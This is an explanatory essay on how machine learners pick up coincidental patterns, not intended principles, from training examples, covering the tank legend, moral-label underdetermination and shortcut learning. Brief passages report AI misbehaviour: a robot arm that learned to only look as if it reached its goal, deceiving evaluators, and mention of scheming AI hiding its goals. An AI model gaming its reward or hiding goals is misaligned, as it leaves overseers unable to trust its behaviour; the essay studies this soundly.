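# How AI systems can learn the wrong values from coincidental patterns in their training examples

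## What is the worry about teaching a machine values by example?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out how to do a task from data, instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most often, the data are examples with the answers attached. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, for example, someone collects a few thousand photographs and labels each one "cat" or "dog". The program is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. At first it guesses, and after each guess the training procedure compares the answer with the label and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have brought the answer closer. This repeats until the answers match the labels.

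That alone is of little use, since the developers already knew what was in those photographs. They want the program to generalise, which means giving correct answers on new cases. A big enough network could simply memorise its training photographs and fail on new ones. So developers usually hold back part of the collection, train the program on the rest, and then test it on the part they held back. A program that has only memorised fails this held-out test, so one that passes has found some regularity that runs through the whole collection.

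The pattern the program learned may not be the one the developers had in mind. The held-out photographs came from the same people, cameras and places as the training photographs, so any quirk in how they were collected appears in both. Results on the held-out photographs therefore show how the program handles similar photographs, but much less about how it handles cases that are out of distribution, meaning unlike those in the training collection.

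The labels can also be moral judgments instead of "cat" and "dog". People label descriptions of actions "wrong" or "acceptable" and hope that the program will learn the intended principle, meaning the rule or concern behind the labels. Suppose they want to teach that taking things without permission is wrong, but in every story they labelled "wrong", the owner finds out and complains. A program could match every label by reacting to the complaint. It would then label a theft acceptable if the owner never noticed it. The complaint is a coincidental pattern, a feature that goes along with the labels in the training examples but is not what the labels are about. The worry is that a machine may learn its values from such a pattern and seem well taught until it meets a case where the pattern and the principle lead to different judgments.

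### The early proposals

Between 2005 and 2009, researchers in machine ethics, a field that tries to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways, proposed several ways to teach machines from cases that people had judged. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, first published in 2011, describes the common idea under question 4.6. Human judges would rate the moral acceptability of thousands of actions, character traits, desires, laws and institutions. The machine would find the principles that connect these cases and apply them to new ones. The same kind of learning had already produced programs that detect underwater mines after seeing hundreds of examples.

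The systems researchers actually built were tiny by comparison. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on a single dilemma, whether a health-care worker should accept a competent adult patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both options on three duties: preventing harm, improving the patient's life, and respecting the patient's autonomy. Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Subtracting the wrong option's scores from the right option's gives three numbers for each case, one per duty. A number is positive if the duty favours the right option and negative if it favours the wrong one.

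| What the patient refuses, and why | Correct answer | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give a few more months, out of a false conviction that the cancer is gone | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
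| Simple surgery for a disfiguring growth on the face, out of resignation | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

From these four cases, and their mirror images as counterexamples, the program derived a rule to try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either any harm or a large loss of benefit. The rule also covered the other 14 of the 18 cases possible in this dilemma. Around the virus case, the program extended the rule to combinations of scores that appeared in none of the judged cases, because no case yet contradicted it there. Anderson and colleagues call this step somewhat speculative. They also say that other ways of dividing up the possible scores would fit, and that they got this one because their software is biased toward constraining as few duties as possible.

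MedEthEx had the advantage that people had already picked out what they considered morally important in each case. The program received each case only as scores on duties that ethicists thought relevant, so it could not learn to rely on the wording of the patient's file.

*What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?* (Rzepka and Araki, 2005) proposes teaching machines values from whatever people write online. The program, meant for household robots, would count how often Japanese web pages mention a thing near words such as "liked" and "loved", and how often near "disliked" and "hated". Cold beer scores well on this measure and warm beer scores badly. Rzepka and Araki planned to use the same measure for stealing and killing. They argued that because most people behave ethically without learning ethics, it might be safer to have machines "imitating millions not few". This approach leaves far more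 room for coincidence than three scores from an ethicist, because it measures both the unpleasantness of warm beer and the wrongness of theft on a single scale.

Others used neural networks. *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (Guarini, 2006) tried a network on moral cases without giving it any principles. *An artificial neural network approach for creating an ethical artificial agent* (Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee, 2009) presented a network that takes in a set of morally relevant factors and classifies an action as permissible or not.

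### Three separate difficulties

MIRI gives three reasons why this is no easy route to a safe superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person.

People disagree about morality, so their labels for training examples conflict. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that their system can learn a principle only as far as ethical experts agree, and they chose medical ethics partly because its experts agree more than those in other areas of applied ethics. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) are more pessimistic in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They quote the philosopher Beavers, who says that more than two thousand years of moral inquiry have produced no consensus on how to tell right from wrong.

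Even if the judges did agree, their cases would come from the present world, and MIRI doubts that lessons from it would lead to correct decisions in a world that a superintelligence had radically reshaped. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) make a similar point about testing in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*. Much work in machine ethics assumed that developers could test an artificial agent in surroundings similar to those where it would later operate. But as agents become more sophisticated, their knowledge, capabilities, incentives and surroundings change, and motivations that once produced harmless behaviour may later cause a catastrophe.

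The remaining difficulty, the coincidental pattern, can arise even when the judges are unanimous and every label is correct; no case in the theft example was mislabelled. It is harder to distinguish from the problem of a changed world, because a change in the world often reveals the mistake. In a radically new situation, even someone with sound principles may not know what to do, because the old judgments give no guidance. But a machine that reacts to complaints has the wrong principle from the start, and would misjudge an ordinary burglary if the owner was on holiday and had not complained. MIRI proposes that designers model in detail the processes that generate human moral judgments, and not rely on surface similarities between cases.

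### The tank story

MIRI illustrates the coincidental pattern with a parable. Researchers take 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks in a forest and 100 photographs of trees. They train a machine on half of each set and test it on the other half, and it classifies all the held-out photographs correctly. Later it does poorly on additional photographs. The researchers had taken their tank pictures on cloudy days and their tree pictures on sunny days, so the machine had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

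The story is useful because the researchers sensibly tested the machine on 100 photographs it had never seen. Such a test guards against memorising, and the machine had instead learned a rule that worked on the new photographs. But all 200 photographs shared the flaw. A tank detector and a cloud detector would both score 100 per cent on them, so the researchers could not have told the two apart however they split the collection into halves.

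The story about the neural network and the tanks probably never happened. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, and any sources they cite are just other retellings. The versions disagree on nearly every detail. The photographs show American tanks, Soviet tanks or plywood cutouts, and the work dates from the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War. In some versions the tanks were photographed under clouds, and in others in sunshine. In another, the network relied on the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range in the morning and the photographer took the empty scenes after lunch. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky attributed the result to two rolls of film that had been developed differently. One man remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of a network.

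Jeff Kaufman (jefftk), in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), noticed one point at which the story went from being called a legend to being told as fact. In a 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduced it as "the legend of" an early application of neural networks. In a book published the same year, Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, told it in almost the same words but left out "the legend of". Yudkowsky was more careful in *Magical Categories* (2008), saying that the parable "might or might not be fact".

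The most likely origin of the tank story is a remark from the audience at a conference. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, wrote to Yudkowsky in 2013 that about half a century earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone presented a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He recalled standing up and saying that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not mention anyone checking this.

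Gwern suspects that the talk concerned work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in 1962–63. If so, Fredkin's objection may well have been mistaken. The project's preliminary studies describe a processing step that removes absolute brightness, and by Kanal's account the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. That kept the results out of print, so nobody contradicted Fredkin's question, and people retelling the story could come to repeat it as a finding.

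An invented story can show that a mistake is possible, but real cases are needed to show how often networks make it, whether a network that could use either tanks or clouds would rely on the clouds, and how long its developers would take to notice. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, described a case from his own laboratory in an account that Gwern reproduces. His team wanted a program that could identify 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, different ones on different days. The program did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, an image that marks which parts of a picture influenced the answer, revealed that it was relying on the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

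Gwern nonetheless thinks the legend exaggerates the danger. In a 2011 study that Gwern discusses, Torralba and Efros tested a program on one collection of images after it had learned to recognise cars from another. Its accuracy fell from 57 to 36 per cent, a large drop, but the program had plainly learned something about cars. Gwern also argues that such errors tend to be self-limiting in a system that stays in use, because every mistake provides a new counterexample for the next round of training. That seems right for insects, but for moral judgments it holds only if somebody recognises the mistake. A theft that the owner never notices, for example, provides no counterexample.

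### Teaching by example today

The developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, first train a network to predict enormous amounts of text, then shape its behaviour with further training. Much of this further training is still teaching by example, though nobody now tries to give an AI system its values using only a few dozen dilemmas that people have judged.

One method is fine-tuning on demonstrations. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Demonstrations are examples of the model behaving as its developers want, such as a question with a good answer. In the other method, people score a model's answers or say which of two they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The reward model then scores new answers during training, and the training procedure adjusts the language model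 towards answers that score well.

A coincidental pattern matters more when an AI system learns from human ratings. Gwern worries less about skewed data than about wrong objectives, because a better algorithm pursues a wrong objective more effectively. A reward model combines the two problems, because the objective is itself learned from examples. Gwern's list of mishaps includes a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which a robot arm's reward came from a network trained to predict human evaluations. The arm learned to stop between the camera and its goal, where it only looked as if it had arrived. The camera angle could mislead the human evaluators as well as the network, so the error may have come partly from the labels and partly from what the network learned from them.

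## Why do the examples not settle which principle is learned?

A principle covers cases that nobody has judged yet, while labels cover only the cases that somebody has. The argument that examples leave the principle open builds on that difference:

1. A principle gives a verdict on every case it covers, labelled or not.
2. A set of labels fixes the verdicts on the cases in the set and on no others.
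3. So if some cases have no label, more than one principle fits the labels, and these principles disagree about some of the unlabelled cases.
4. Training and held-out tests both work by comparing a program's answers with labels. On that comparison, all the principles that fit get the same perfect score.
5. So something other than the labels decides which of them the program adopts, and nothing guarantees that it will be the one the labellers had in mind.

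Underdetermination means that the same examples fit more than one principle. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one of those principles over the others. Hardly anyone disputes that several principles always fit, but people disagree about how often a learner's bias favours the intended one.

### A small example with every rule counted

Suppose people describe an action by whether it harms someone, whether anyone complains, whether it involves deception and whether it involves money. These four yes-or-no features allow 16 cases. A rule labels each case "wrong" or "acceptable", so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible rules, most of them absurd.

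The labellers want to teach that harming people is wrong. They label eight cases, and someone complains in every case with harm and in no case without it. Each row of this table stands for four cases, because deception and money can each be present or absent.

| Harm | Complaint | Label | "Wrong if harmful" | "Wrong if someone complains" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
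| No | No | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Yes | No | None | Wrong | Acceptable |
| No | Yes | None | Acceptable | Wrong |

The eight labels fit 256 rules, one for each way of filling in the eight missing verdicts. Both rules in the table are among them. If the developers train a program on six of the labelled cases and test it on the other two, both rules get those two right. But the rules disagree on all eight unlabelled cases.

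The 256 rules also include "wrong if harmful and someone complains", and stranger ones such as "go by harm if money is involved and by complaints if it isn't". For any unlabelled case, exactly 128 of the rules give "wrong" and 128 give "acceptable". A learner that gave all the rules equal weight would therefore have no basis for choosing an answer.

Labelling a separating case, one on which the intended principle and a rival disagree, eliminates that rival but can leave many others. If the labellers add a harmful act that nobody complained about and mark it "wrong", they eliminate the complaint rule and 127 others, but 128 remain. Each further label halves the number, so getting down to one rule takes all 16 labels, which leaves no new cases to judge.

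Practical learners avoid this by considering only some of the possible rules. Suppose the program can only represent rules that require certain features to be present or absent, such as "wrong if there is harm and no money involved". There are 81 such rules, plus the rule that nothing is ever wrong. Only three fit the eight labels: "harm", "complaint", and "harm and complaint together". Adding one harmful act without a complaint, labelled "wrong", leaves only the intended rule, "harm".

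This restriction is a simple inductive bias. It prevents the program from representing the rule "wrong if harmful or deceptive", so if the labellers meant that rule, the program can't learn it from any number of examples.

In *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, works through the textbook version of this exercise, which is to learn which days are good for tennis from the sky, temperature, humidity and wind. These four features allow 24 kinds of day and 16,777,216 possible concepts, of which the restricted format can express 109. With forty yes-or-no features, there are over a trillion possible cases, and a learner open to every concept would need a label for each. In the restricted format, 64 examples could be enough if each one halved the remaining candidates. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", because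 the evidence eliminates so few concepts compared with those the learner never considered.

### Smiles and shadows

Later that year, Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to machine values in *Magical Categories*, which criticised a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then build what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values.

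Yudkowsky first counts the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels. Each pixel is black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits. A concept divides those images into ones that belong and ones that don't, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. No collection of photographs could narrow these down without a strong inductive bias.

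He gives a toy dataset in which a machine sees three smiles labelled positive, and eight pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car labelled negative. Later the machine becomes a superintelligence and encounters new things, including a fourth smile, some galaxies and tiny smiley faces built out of molecules. It could count the fourth smile as positive and reject the molecular faces, or it could count both as positive. Either choice agrees with all eleven labels. The machine's choice depends on how it generalises, but whether that choice is correct depends on what people want. Hibbard objected that a machine that intelligent would never confuse a smile with a molecular smiley face.

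Yudkowsky compares the labels to a shadow, because different concepts can produce the same labels just as differently shaped objects can cast the same shadow. People draw on everything they know and care about when they decide whether a picture shows a smile, but the machine receives only a plus or a minus. People would reject a molecular smiley face because of values they never needed when labeling pictures of frowns and cats, so those values had no effect on the labels.

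The ratings that developers collect for language models have the same weakness. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a collection of human judgments about model answers. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!", which is nonsense. In one answer, the assistant apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. In a longer one, it describes what it is there for, names the two words it doesn't know and asks for context. The annotator preferred the longer answer.

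The annotator's written explanation for choosing the longer answer was about tone. The shorter answer seemed a little snarky, and asking for English seemed dismissive. Without that explanation, the obvious guess would be that the annotator liked the longer answer's completeness. A reward model trained only on the choice could just as well learn to favour long answers as considerate ones. More ratings would help if some involved short answers that were kind and long ones that weren't.

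### Grue and quus

Telling a learner to choose the simplest rule that fits the examples is incomplete advice, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for any object that is either green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

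Goodman argued that whether "grue" seems contrived depends on the language one starts with. It seems contrived to us because its definition mentions a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define "green" as grue for things examined before the date and bleen for everything else, so "green" would seem contrived to them.

The same kind of redescription works on the 16 cases. Call a case "matched" if harm and complaint are both present or both absent. Every case can then be described by complaint, match, deception and money without losing any information about harm. The harm rule and the complaint rule were equally short in the original description. In the new one, the complaint rule is still short, but the harm rule becomes "wrong if someone complains in a matched case or nobody complains in an unmatched one". A program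 that favours short rules would now choose the complaint rule. So a preference for simplicity only picks out a rule once it is settled which features count as basic.

Goodman's own solution was that people are right to keep using the words that have served them in past predictions. Labellers share that history with one another, but a neural network forms its own features during training, which may not match the labellers' words.

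Saul Kripke's example, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raises a doubt about the teacher as well. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so they should have answered 5. All their earlier sums fit both operations. They could reply that they learned to add by counting things, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

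People can find out whether emeralds are green or grue by waiting and looking. Waiting doesn't settle whether someone meant plus or quus, because the question is what makes one answer the correct continuation of what the person was doing before. Similarly, nothing about the people who gave moral labels, including their past judgments, may fix what they meant for cases they had never considered. If nothing does, there is no complete intended principle for the machine to learn. Kripke reads Wittgenstein as saying that people can only check one another's answers against those of their community, which doesn't help much when the community is divided.

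Few people accept that "plus" might have meant "quus", but moral words do have unclear meanings in borderline cases. This makes it harder to solve the problem by writing the principle down. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that two people can hold the same principle and still reasonably judge a case differently, because the principle leaves open which cases it covers and how much weight it has against other principles.

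### What the counting does and doesn't prove

One might use a counting argument here: if almost all the rules that fit the examples are wrong, the program has almost certainly learned a wrong one. By this reasoning, the chance of learning the harm rule would be 1 in 256 for the 16 cases, and the chance of learning any particular concept would be practically zero for photographs.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues in reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. The paper is about scheming, in which an AI hides its own goals behind good behaviour, but the reply applies here too. One of its examples is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million four-digit addition problems, and 19,999 possible answers to each. Of all the functions that fit the 992 solved problems,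 the share that gets at least half of the remaining problems right is too small for ordinary high-precision software to compute. The network still did well on new problems.

A network can classify its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, produced such networks by rewarding them for failing on held-out examples. The networks were right less than 53 per cent of the time on those examples, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at a different one, which scored 98.5 per cent.

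Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to treat every function as equally likely. Counting works for lottery tickets because the organisers give each ticket the same chance, but nobody has done this for the functions a neural network might learn. The count also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The online essay *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a random line drawn across a circle and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on that circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is a third, a half or a quarter, depending on whether one chooses the line's endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint at random. Likewise, the harm rule is one of 256 rules if all the fitting rules count, one of three in the restricted format, and one of two if a rule may mention only a single feature.

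The essay's author grants in the comments that a count is still some evidence, though weaker the less it has to do with how developers train these systems. The author also points out that most of the possible DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would not give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily.

Belrose and Pope are right that the number of rival rules proves very little, but one plausible rival is enough to cause the problem, even without the other 254. Their evidence, the addition experiment, doesn't show whether a network would learn the harm rule or the complaint rule. It tested the network on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, and the harm and complaint rules both work perfectly on new cases of the same kind as their training examples. The experiment does show that a network can find a regularity that runs through its training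 examples, but the weather in the tank story was also such a regularity.

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner, and any of these would get the barn painted. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks with equal scores on the training data can compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently elsewhere. They add that, in the statistical theory they use, a learner with few examples can favour a simple rule that gets some labels wrong over a complicated one that gets more of them right, so including a few examples on which the possible principles disagree might not be enough.

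### Three reasons why a separating case is missing

How hard it is to tell the intended principle from its rival depends on why the training examples contain no case that separates them.

The pattern may be a coincidence in the sample. Suppose owners complain about nine thefts in ten. In a collection of 20 thefts, there is then a 12 per cent chance that the owners complained about every one. For 100 thefts, the chance is less than one in 37,000. More data therefore removes the problem, provided it comes from the world at large. Another thousand tank photographs from the same cloudy day would not have helped. Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, offers guarantees for this situation. In its standard framework, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learner that does well on enough random examples will probably do well on further examples from the same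 source.

Two features may also go together throughout the present world. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers three quantities: how many human-shaped things appear to be happy, how big they are, and how much they matter morally. In nearly all of human experience, things that look like happy people are roughly two metres tall and really are people. A million accurate examples would therefore fit "happy people are good" and "human-shaped things that look happy are good" equally well, and another million from the same world would not help. Examples of cheap robots that imitate happiness would distinguish the two principles, but the labellers might never think to include any. Soares suspects that people would overlook many other such cases, so he wants a system that can notice these omissions and ask about them.

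This matters most for a machine that acts on its values. A program that only sorts photographs of people may never come across an imitation. But a machine that tries to maximise the number of happy-looking things will tend to make imitations, because it can make more of them if they are small and need few resources. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an optimiser often sets the variables left out of its objective to extreme values.

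Soares describes a small-scale real case, a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an algorithm searched for a design for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. It found one that used the printed tracks on a physical circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. People had not thought of radio reception as a relevant feature of the board. Soares expects tests to have the same weakness, because a dimension that people leave out of the training examples will probably be missing from the tests too.

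Belrose and Pope are less concerned. They discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's surroundings, little black dots are often flies, so a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies. Fodor thought natural selection could not distinguish the two. Belrose and Pope answer that neither natural selection nor training needs to, as long as the system behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet. That is a good answer for a frog, but it is less reassuring for a machine that can build things and so create situations nobody expected, as in Soares's example.

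Theory can't determine which principle a system will learn from its examples without further assumptions. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends PAC learning to a learner that sees only some of many imperfect stand-ins for the real objective and has to do well on the rest. The paper's guarantees depend on someone supplying correct assumptions about how the stand-ins the learner has seen relate to those it hasn't.

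Finally, the relevant consideration may never have come up in the training examples. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagines training a machine on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. His example of a case those pictures would not cover is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose husband and parents fought for years in court over whether doctors should remove her feeding tube, which they did in 2005. No ancient Greek lay breathing for years with most of the brain destroyed, so nobody who labelled the pictures would have had to decide whether to keep such a person alive, and the labels could not teach the machine how to decide.

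People know the answer to the case of the happy-looking robots as soon as someone shows it to them, but they had to work out what they thought about Schiavo, and they came to different conclusions. Adding a label to the collection is easy, but only once there is an answer.

Some unprecedented cases are much easier. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never met the man. People want many things for the sake of other things, and a scorpion would threaten the cousin's health. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome is its worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes, weighted by how much the person cares about them. Suppose flu counts as −10 for someone, staying well counts as 0,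 and a vaccination cuts the risk of flu from 20 to 5 per cent. The vaccination is then worth +1.5 to that person, even if they have never heard of it.

A machine that knew people's more basic values and their beliefs about causes could use this to predict their attitudes to new technologies and catastrophes that no example covers. This narrows the gap considerably, but it works best where the more basic values all support the same attitude, as they do with scorpions. In the Schiavo case, people could agree on the medical facts and still disagree about what continued life in that condition was worth.

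### Is this only a textbook error?

When Luke Muehlhauser announced MIRI's FAQ online in 2011 as the *Singularity FAQ*, a commenter objected to the passage about coincidental patterns. The commenter wrote that the tank story describes a textbook error in machine learning, so it poorly illustrates a fundamental problem unless someone argues that the error is fundamental in this case. Muehlhauser replied that a textbook error nobody has yet solved is a good match for a fundamental problem. The commenter answered that such errors are "routinely being solved in practice", which is why they are in the textbooks.

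The commenter is right about tanks. There are plenty of tanks in sunshine and empty forests under cloud, so a team that notices the mistake can photograph them. It can likewise collect examples of thefts with and without complaints. Coincidences in a sample are a common problem with a well-known remedy, and the FAQ weakened its case by using one to illustrate the worry.

The remedy doesn't carry over directly to features that go together throughout the present world, because there are no counterexamples to photograph. Developers can still invent cases, such as by describing a robot that imitates happiness and asking people to judge it. This is easier for a system that learns from text than for one that needs photographs. But developers have to think of the robot first, and in ordinary engineering people usually learn what they overlooked from a failure. If the first failure comes from a very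 powerful machine, they may learn it too late.

The objection doesn't apply at all to considerations that have never come up. Engineers can correct a tank detector because they already know which photographs contain tanks. The same commenter made a fairer point in response to the FAQ's warning that a machine trained on present-day cases might decide wrongly in a radically changed world, noting that humans might too.

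## What decides which pattern a neural network picks up?

Training changes a network a little at a time, so the patterns that reduce its errors fastest gain an early advantage. A program small enough to work out by hand shows how much this matters.

### A program with two weights

Suppose a program classifies actions as "wrong" or "acceptable" using two numbers. The harm number is +1 if the action harms someone and −1 if it doesn't. The complaint number is +3 if someone complains and −3 if nobody does. The complaint values are further from zero because complaints are more conspicuous. A description might include three sentences about the complaint and only a few words about the harm. The program multiplies each number by an adjustable weight and adds the two products to get a score. A positive score means "wrong" and a negative one means "acceptable". The labellers want the verdict to depend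 only on harm, but in the training examples, someone complains exactly when the action harms someone.

Training lowers the loss, a measure of how bad the program's answers are. With logistic loss, a common choice for yes-or-no questions, each example costs ln(1 + e^−m). The margin m is the score if the label is "wrong" and minus the score if the label is "acceptable", so it is positive whenever the program agrees with the label. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For an example labelled "wrong", the rule is:

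change in weight = step size × 1/(1 + e^m) × the feature's number

For an example labelled "acceptable", the change has the opposite sign. The middle factor scales the example's effect on the weights. It is one half when the margin is zero and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

Both weights start at zero, and every example raises the complaint weight three times as much as the harm weight. However long training lasts, the harm weight is therefore some positive number c and the complaint weight is 3c. If someone then harms a person who never complains, the score is c × 1 + 3c × (−3) = c − 9c = −8c. This is negative, so the program outputs "acceptable".

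The complaint number is three times as large as the harm number, but it has nine times the influence, because its weight grows three times as fast and is then multiplied by a number three times as large. The larger number has this advantage whether or not its pattern is a coincidence. If harm had size 3 and complaints had size 1, the program would learn to go by harm.

Longer training doesn't help. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when some weighted sum can get every example right, the weights keep growing in this kind of training, but their ratio approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. That solution is the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Here those weights are 0.1 for harm and 0.3 for complaints, the same 1:3 ratio.

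### Adding a few separating cases

Now suppose one training example in ten is a separating case, either harm without a complaint, labelled "wrong", or a complaint without harm, labelled "acceptable". In the long run, the program learns the intended principle, because the maximum-margin solution becomes a weight of 1 for harm and 0 for complaints. Any reliance on complaints would lower the margin on the separating cases.

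It starts out in the other direction. At the first step, the nine ordinary examples in ten push the complaint weight up and the separating case pushes it down. The complaint weight therefore grows 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 times as fast as the harm weight. With a step size of 0.1, and each step averaging over all the examples, training goes like this:

| Steps | Harm's contribution to the score | Complaint's contribution | Margin when they agree | Margin on separating cases |
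|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 |

For almost the first hundred steps, the program gets every separating case wrong and everything else right. Its accuracy is 90 per cent, which might satisfy a developer who stopped training then. Afterwards the complaint's contribution settles near 1.1, while harm's contribution slowly outgrows it. Even after 1,000 steps, a complaint four times as conspicuous as usual would outweigh the harm.

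In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved that the coincidental feature's influence relative to the intended feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. It shrinks more slowly when the two features agree more often. Early in training, all examples affect the network's weights about equally, so the majority, where the features agree, determines the direction of learning. By the time the examples where the features disagree could correct it, the weight updates have become small.

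The researchers also tested this in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a feature that agreed with the labels in one copy and disagreed in the other. Then they duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. The duplicates contained no new information, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the added feature.

Real networks have far more than two features to learn from, and the extra features can change even the long-run result. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used almost the same set-up in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their coincidental feature had size 10 and agreed with the label in 90 per cent of 1,000 training examples, but they also gave each example another 298 numbers of random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the program got every training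 example right. On test data where the coincidental feature usually disagreed with the label, it scored below 40 per cent, worse than guessing.

The program had used the coincidence for the ordinary examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. Puli and colleagues proved that, with a large enough coincidental feature, enough noise and few enough exceptions, this combination needs smaller weights than relying on the intended feature, so the maximum-margin solution uses it. A handful of examples that separate the two features therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the intended one, because it can memorise those examples one by one.

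Puli and colleagues propose changing the loss. Logistic loss keeps falling as a margin grows, so margins on the easy examples can become much larger than the others. The losses they use instead start rising again once a margin passes a threshold, which pushes all the margins towards the same value. In the two-weight program, the margins on ordinary and separating cases can be equal only if the complaint weight is zero. But if there are no separating cases, any mixture of harm and complaints gives equal margins, so the new loss can't distinguish between the mixtures.

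### Shortcut learning and gradient starvation

Researchers call a rule like "wrong if someone complains" a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position, and when the shapes appeared elsewhere it did no better than guessing.

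Which pattern the network learned depended on its architecture, which is part of its inductive bias, as well as on the pictures. In a fully connected network like this one, each position in the image has its own weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this would have prevented the position shortcut.

They also describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the program could predict it reasonably well while having learned little about the disease itself.

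A network that has found a shortcut could still learn the intended feature too. Gradient starvation is one reason it may not. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term, and the two-weight program shows the effect. In the version without separating cases, again with a step size of 0.1, the harm weight would reach about 2.2 after 100 steps if the program were trained on the harm number alone. With the complaint number present, it reaches about 0.46. The complaint number has already made the margins large, so the examples barely change the weights any more, and the harm weight almost stops growing even though nothing is wrong with harm as a feature.

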